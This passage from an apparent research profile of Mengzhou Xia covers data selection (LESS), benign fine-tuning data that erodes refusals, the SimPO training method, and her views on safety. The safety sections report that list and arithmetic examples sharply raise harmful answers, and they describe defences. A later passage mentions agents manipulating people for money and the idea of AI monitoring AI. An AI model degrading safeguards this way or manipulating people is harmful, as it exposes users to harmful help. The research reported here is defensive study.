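*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) improves on RDS+ by compressing the representations, so that selecting data takes less computation. A model trained on 100,000 examples selected this way from 2 million scored 0.6 points higher than one trained on all 2 million.

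*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) kept gradients but computed them only for the model's last layer, which turns internal representations into probabilities for the next token. That gradient depends only on the representations and on how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual token, so the model can compute it as it processes the text, without a backward calculation through all its layers. This cut the computation for the gradients by a factor of 9.7. Across 60 combinations of model, task and amount of data, the test scores differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average and from those of random selection by 2.6.

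*LESSER* also omits the warm-up that appeared essential in the original experiments. The full version of LESS is now hard for a developer to justify given the computation it requires, but its basic idea of comparing gradients has held up well.

### Harmless data that weakens safety

The same comparison can also be used to find data that teaches a model something its developer does not want. Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the need for this clear in October 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which studied what happens to a model's safety training when a customer later fine-tunes it. Peter Henderson, later Xia's co-author, was one of the project's two supervisors.

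The team trained the models on popular instruction datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, to imitate a customer with no bad intentions. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers. After one pass of training on Alpaca, the share of clearly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both.

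He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked in *What is in Your Safe Data?* which harmless training examples weaken a model's safety. Xia and He were equal first authors. The paper appeared at COLM, a conference on language models, and according to Xia's publication list it won a best paper award at an ICLR workshop.

The researchers first removed openly harmful material and examples written for safety training from Alpaca and Dolly. They then ranked the remaining benign examples in two ways. The gradient method, a simplified form of LESS, estimates whether an example would push the model towards answering harmful requests or towards refusing them. The representation method finds examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to those of harmful ones. Either ranking lets a developer audit a dataset before training on it.

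To check the rankings, the team fine-tuned some models on 100 flagged examples and others on 100 random ones. The table shows what percentage of 520 harmful requests each model answered harmfully.

| Model and source of examples | 100 random | 100 flagged by representation | 100 flagged by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 13.0 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 8.2 | 31.8 | 53.3 |
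| Llama-2-13B-Chat, Alpaca | 28.8 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat, Alpaca | 25.9 | 57.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct, Alpaca | 34.2 | 49.3 | 48.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0%. Fine-tuning on the flagged Alpaca examples raised it about as much as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, which raised it to 65.8%. The examples for all four models were selected using Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the effect carried over to models not used in the selection, although it was much weaker for Google's Gemma.

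### Why lists and arithmetic?

Many of the flagged examples were simple sums or requests for lists, such as naming three planets. To test whether this was a coincidence, He and colleagues randomly picked list and arithmetic examples from Alpaca. Training on 100 list examples led to a harmful-response rate of 39.4%, and training on 100 arithmetic examples led to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for a random mixture. Ordinary answers also weakened safety more when the researchers rewrote them as lists, even though the subject stayed the same.

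They suggest this happens because safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response. A refusal typically opens with an apology, while a list opens with "1." and a sum with a number. Training on many answers with such direct openings may make the model less likely to begin with a refusal, and once it starts answering, it tends to continue. In her 2025 lecture, Xia likewise blamed the "affirmative, concrete response styles" of such data.

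The gradients only partly support another explanation, that these examples train the model in the same direction as harmful ones. The cosine similarity with harmful examples was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and about −0.04 for random data. The signs fit this explanation, but the values are tiny, and lists and GSM8K problems did about equal damage despite the fivefold difference in similarity.

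### How far to trust the rankings

All the models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The language model GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. A cruder measure, which counts every response without a typical refusal phrase as harmful, gave 94.6% where GPT-3.5 gave 71.0%. Results also varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the gradient method on Dolly.

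A developer cannot reliably make fine-tuning safer by choosing examples from the bottom of the ranking. This worked well with the gradient method on Alpaca, where the rate was 3.8%, but on Dolly the bottom 100 examples led to a rate of 17.5%, twice that for random examples.

Models fine-tuned on the 100 lowest-ranked GSM8K examples gave harmful responses 19.4% of the time, compared with 41.0% for random examples. Luxi He and colleagues describe the resulting models as similarly good at arithmetic. But random examples raised accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0%, while the safer ones raised it only to 19.2%, losing most of an already small gain. The representation method ranked this dataset in reverse, with its lowest-ranked examples causing more harm than its highest-ranked ones. It would be unwise to rely on either ranking without testing the finished model.

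### Causes and defences

Researchers still disagree about why harmless data weakens safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations besides the first-words one, including that safety depends on a small share of the parameters and that certain features of the new data override it.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that later training steps can damage safety even when the first steps leave it untouched, because the direction of training changes as the parameters change. If so, an audit based on the start of training, like the gradient method of He and colleagues, will miss some of the danger. They had suggested using more points from the training run.

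Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning disrupts the narrow pathway near the model's output that turns internal representations relevant to safety into refusals, but leaves the representations themselves in place. They reject conflicting gradients as the main cause of the loss of refusals. They found the disruption after only 100 benign examples. Their account would explain why a few safety examples can bring refusals back, and why the model's other abilities suffer much less.

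That makes adding safety examples an obvious defence, though earlier results were mixed. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, the harmful-response rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%. Gentler training also helps. The same team saw more damage with larger training steps than with the officially recommended settings, and Guo and colleagues found that LoRA protects refusals at first, but less so as the amount of fine-tuning data grows.

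Ordinary content filters are little use here because the examples contain no harmful content. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a filter for such examples, based on the observation that benign fine-tuning makes models more compliant in general. They present it as a more efficient and less noisy way to find risky examples than earlier methods.

Qi and colleagues also recommend testing every fine-tuned model on a broad set of harmful requests and withholding any that fail. This is the most dependable defence for a developer who does not intend to weaken the model, because it works no matter what caused the damage.

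## Preference training, the thesis and the move to OpenAI (2024–2026)

Instruction tuning gives a model one good answer to each request. Preference optimization, which usually comes next, gives it two answers and trains it to favour the better one. In her 2025 lecture, Xia used the example of a question about Princeton's mascot, where the better answer is the tiger and the worse one is a "wise squirrel".

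Xia and Yu Meng developed SimPO (simple preference optimization), a simpler method for this kind of training. Chen lists Meng as a 2023 visiting PhD student in her group who is now an assistant professor at the University of Virginia. Meng and Xia shared first authorship of *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### DPO and its reference model

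The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss for one pair is

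$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a reference model, usually a frozen copy made before this stage. The difference $d(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's log-probability. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. DPO rewards the model for raising the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected answer's.

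A preferred answer can lead on DPO's measure and still be less likely per token than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −15 to a preferred answer of 10 tokens and −5 to a rejected answer of 5 tokens. (Numbers closer to zero mean more likely.) If training raises the first to −12 and leaves the second unchanged, the preferred answer leads by 3 on DPO's measure before scaling. But its average per token is −1.2, still worse than the rejected answer's −1.0.

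When a model generates text, it roughly favours responses with a high average log probability per token, without using a reference model. Meng and colleagues found that, among training pairs that DPO's measure ranked correctly, this average ranked almost half incorrectly. They suspected that this mismatch limited DPO's performance.

### How SimPO works

SimPO uses the average itself as the score:

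$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma \left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the other. The objective no longer includes a reference model.

Take a preferred answer of 10 tokens with a total log-probability of −8 and a rejected one of 5 tokens with −5. The totals favour the rejected answer, simply because it is shorter. The averages, −0.8 and −1.0, favour the preferred one. With a scale of 2 the preferred answer leads by 0.4, which is 0.6 short of a margin of 1, so the loss is

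$$-\log \sigma(0.4 - 1) = \log(1 + e^{0.6}) \approx 1.04$$

Without the margin, the loss would be 0.51. The margin also makes the gradient from this pair about 60% larger, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers even though the model already ranks them correctly. The pair reaches the target when the averages differ by 0.5.

Averaging matters more than the margin. On one version of Mistral-7B, dropping the margin cut the score on the paper's main test from 21.5 to 16.8, while dropping the averaging cut it to 11.9 and the model began to write long, repetitive answers. On another version, where the best margin was only 0.3, dropping the margin lowered the score only slightly.

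Averaging also explains much of the advantage over DPO in the first case. When the researchers kept DPO's reference model but divided its scores by length, DPO reached 21.0, almost the same as SimPO. The same change made DPO worse on the other version, where preferred and rejected answers were already similar in length.

### Results against DPO

The main tests were AlpacaEval 2, with 805 general questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500 mostly technical ones. In both, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one from a version of GPT-4 and picks the better one. The AlpacaEval scores here correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

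The researchers did the instruction tuning themselves for the models marked "base", while the "Instruct" models had already been tuned by their developers. Each Instruct model generated five answers to every request, and the researchers used a reward model to select the best and worst as a training pair.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
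| Mistral-7B (base) | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, stronger reward model | 48.2 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, stronger reward model | 67.8 | 72.4 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

SimPO scored higher in every comparison, but its lead on Arena-Hard nearly disappeared with the better models. The 1.2-point gain for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is within the margin of error. Better data also mattered more than the choice of method, since DPO with the stronger reward model beat SimPO with the weaker one. Meng and colleagues observe that good data and a good starting model shrink the differences between methods.

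The SimPO paper also says that the method does not make answers substantially longer. On AlpacaEval, SimPO's answers were up to 26% longer than DPO's, though slightly shorter for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As evidence that SimPO does not exploit length, the paper says that its length-corrected scores are consistently higher than its uncorrected ones. This is true for three of the four original models, but the correction lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score from 34.8 to 32.1.

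SimPO modestly reduced computation, cutting running time by about 20% and memory per chip by about 10% compared with a standard DPO program. A DPO program can match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately, before the main training.

### What happened to arithmetic

Both methods often made models worse at GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

| Model | Before preference training | After DPO | After SimPO |
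|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

One possible reason is that both losses depend only on the gap between the two answers. A model can widen the gap while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In arithmetic, a right and a wrong answer may differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", so making the wrong answer less likely easily makes the right one less likely too. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers raised a later Llama model's GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 53.7 to 41.4.

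Users complained about the Llama-3 model that the team released. On a different version of the arithmetic test, it scored 57.4, down from 78.5 before SimPO. Halving the size of the training steps kept the arithmetic score at 77.0 while AlpacaEval still rose from 26.0 to 44.6, which looks like the better trade-off for most purposes. Gemma's arithmetic score did not fall, and the researchers could not explain why the two models differed.

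In a 2024 research summary, Xia called DPO's regularization, which pulls the model towards a reference model, "unnecessary". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model can drift without this regularization, and that SimPO may therefore be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. *SimPO* also acknowledges that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse. The arithmetic results do not settle whether the regularization is needed, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct's performance fell about as much with it as without it.

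The training data mostly concerned helpfulness, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly account for safety or honesty. They point to good results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where SimPO beat DPO on three of the four original models. They did not measure how the trained models responded to harmful requests, so the paper does not show whether SimPO weakens safety training, as ordinary fine-tuning can.

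### A small model on Chatbot Arena

The best-known product of the work was a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B. According to Xia's lecture, training it took 50,000 pairs and less than two hours on eight H100 chips. It scored 72.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 55.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The team then submitted the model to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In September 2024 it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Xia's November 2024 slide gives the improvement as 18 places and still ranks the model first in its size class.

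The votes confirmed that preference training had improved the model for real users, which the automatic tests alone could not show. These votes were weaker evidence for SimPO itself, because the team did not submit its DPO version. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO accounted for 16.7 of the 21.3 points gained over the original model.

### Later comparisons

Developers took up SimPO quickly. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, includes a ready-made version of the loss, *torchtune.rlhf.loss.SimPOLoss*. Xia counted more than 1.2 million downloads in the nine months before her lecture.

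Other researchers disagree about whether SimPO is better than DPO. *ComPO* (2025) calls it "one of the best variants" of DPO and builds on it with a method that improved SimPO's results on every model and test in the paper. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, recommends SimPO as the default for most developers with moderate computing power and reasonable data, but its evidence that SimPO outperforms DPO comes from the original SimPO paper. The review also cites an earlier finding by Ivison and colleagues that better data improved results by 8%, while replacing DPO with reinforcement learning improved them by 2.5%.

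The most careful comparison is also the least favourable to SimPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested DPO, SimPO and several related methods on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They gave all the methods the same two-stage training and tried at least six values of the scale and four step sizes. After tuning, every other method performed "similarly or worse than DPO".

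The most important factor was whether a method compared the two answers with each other or scored each one separately. Comparing them worked better, and DPO and SimPO both do that. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out another similarity, which is that SimPO can be treated as having a reference model that considers every token equally likely. Such a model subtracts the same amount from every answer's average log-probability per token, so that amount cancels out of the loss.

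Uneven tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Meng and colleagues stressed the importance of tuning and tuned every method, but they tried twelve combinations of scale and margin for SimPO and only three values of the scale for DPO, with the same range of step sizes for both. This gave them more chances to find a good setting for SimPO. SimPO is still a simple method that works about as well as DPO and takes slightly less computation, but the claim that it is consistently better looks doubtful.

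### The thesis

Xia's 2025 thesis has the same title as her lecture that spring, *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Training Open Language Models*. The Pareto frontier here is the curve showing the best performance achievable with each amount of computation. Developers can move along it by using more computation, but they need a better method to raise it. Xia calls such methods "compute multipliers" and sorts her work into three kinds.

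- **Compression** produces a small model from a larger one, as in Sheared LLaMA.
- **Data selection** gets more from a fixed number of training examples, as in LESS.
- **New objectives** change the loss while keeping the model and data the same, as in SimPO.

She motivated this with the price of training. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by commercial standards, took 1.5 million GPU-hours to train and cost more than $3 million. She estimated that the same training would occupy Princeton's cluster for about four months. She also showed that in January 2025 people were adapting small Llama and Qwen models more often than large ones, and gave customization and use on phones or laptops as reasons to want small models.

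The three gains are hard to compare because compression and data selection mainly save computation, with the hidden drawbacks already described, while SimPO is mainly meant to produce better answers from the same data. The idea of a curve that methods can raise still connects them usefully, because a university lab that cannot afford a larger training run can still look for a better training method.

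Xia also helped build tests that were difficult for models. Her publication list includes CharXiv, which covers understanding charts from scientific papers, BRIGHT, which covers searches that require reasoning rather than matching words, and LitSearch, which covers finding scientific papers.

Her research plans began with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. She asked whether these models could find more effective patterns of thinking and apply them outside mathematics and programming. A longer-term goal was an "AI scientist" that forms hypotheses and runs experiments with little human oversight.

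### Views on safety

Three of the lecture's closing slides concern safety, each for a different kind of system. Xia describes chat models as "easy to jailbreak", meaning that a user can get around their safety training and obtain harmful answers. She also cites an assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and notes that reasoning models can give malicious users more detailed and better-organised help.

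She is also concerned that agents, which act on a user's behalf, may cause harm even without a malicious user. An agent may find a harmful shortcut to its goal, and her example is manipulating people to earn money. She asks how researchers can systematically identify and evaluate such behaviour, and suggests "AI monitoring AI", in which one system gives feedback on another's decisions.

These are notes on slides, not a developed position. They do not cover how the monitoring would work, what would happen if the monitor had the same faults as the system it monitored, or how serious or likely she thinks the risks are.

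The first concern has the most support in her research, since she co-wrote several papers on weaknesses in safety training. Her 2024 summary also lists evaluating the safety and transparency of language models as an interest, under "additional work". She uses "alignment" there mainly to mean making models follow instructions and perform chosen tasks well, which is narrower than its usual meaning in discussions of AI risk.

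### After the PhD

Xia has continued to publish with her Princeton colleagues. In 2025 she co-authored *Goedel-Prover*, about an open model for proving mathematical theorems. That year she also worked with Meng and Chen again, on *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*.

Xia was a middle author on a later paper, *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the COLM conference in 2026. It studies how web-search agents handle questions that take dozens of searches to answer. The team first looked at why existing agents failed. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and one common design filled that space by loading the full text of ten web pages after each search. Another summarised the pages first, but used up its allowance of searches and page visits before finding the answer.

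Their alternative, SLIM, separates searching from reading. A search returns only titles, web addresses and short extracts. The model then chooses a page to open and receives only the section most relevant to its question. At regular intervals it summarises its work so far and continues from the summary.

Using OpenAI's o3, SLIM scored 56% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and 33% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It beat the best open-source alternative by 8 and 6 points, respectively, while making between a sixth and a quarter as many searches and page visits.

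| Model and search program | BrowseComp score | Searches and page visits | Cost per question, US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 Flash, Search-o1 | 7.7 | 155.3 | 15.9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash, SLIM | 17.3 | 51.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Search-o1 | 6.0 | 45.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SLIM | 20.0 | 70.5 | 12.5 |

The savings depended on the model. With GLM-4.7 Flash, SLIM was better and cheaper than Search-o1, the main rival. With GPT-OSS-120B, it was much better but cost nearly three times as much, partly because the model searched for longer.

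The paper lists the authors' affiliations as Princeton and the company Samaya AI, so it is not evidence of what Xia does at OpenAI. Her homepage gives her job title as member of technical staff, which does not identify a project. Her Carnegie Mellon appointment had probably not begun by late September 2026, since Chen's lab page still listed her as "incoming" then.
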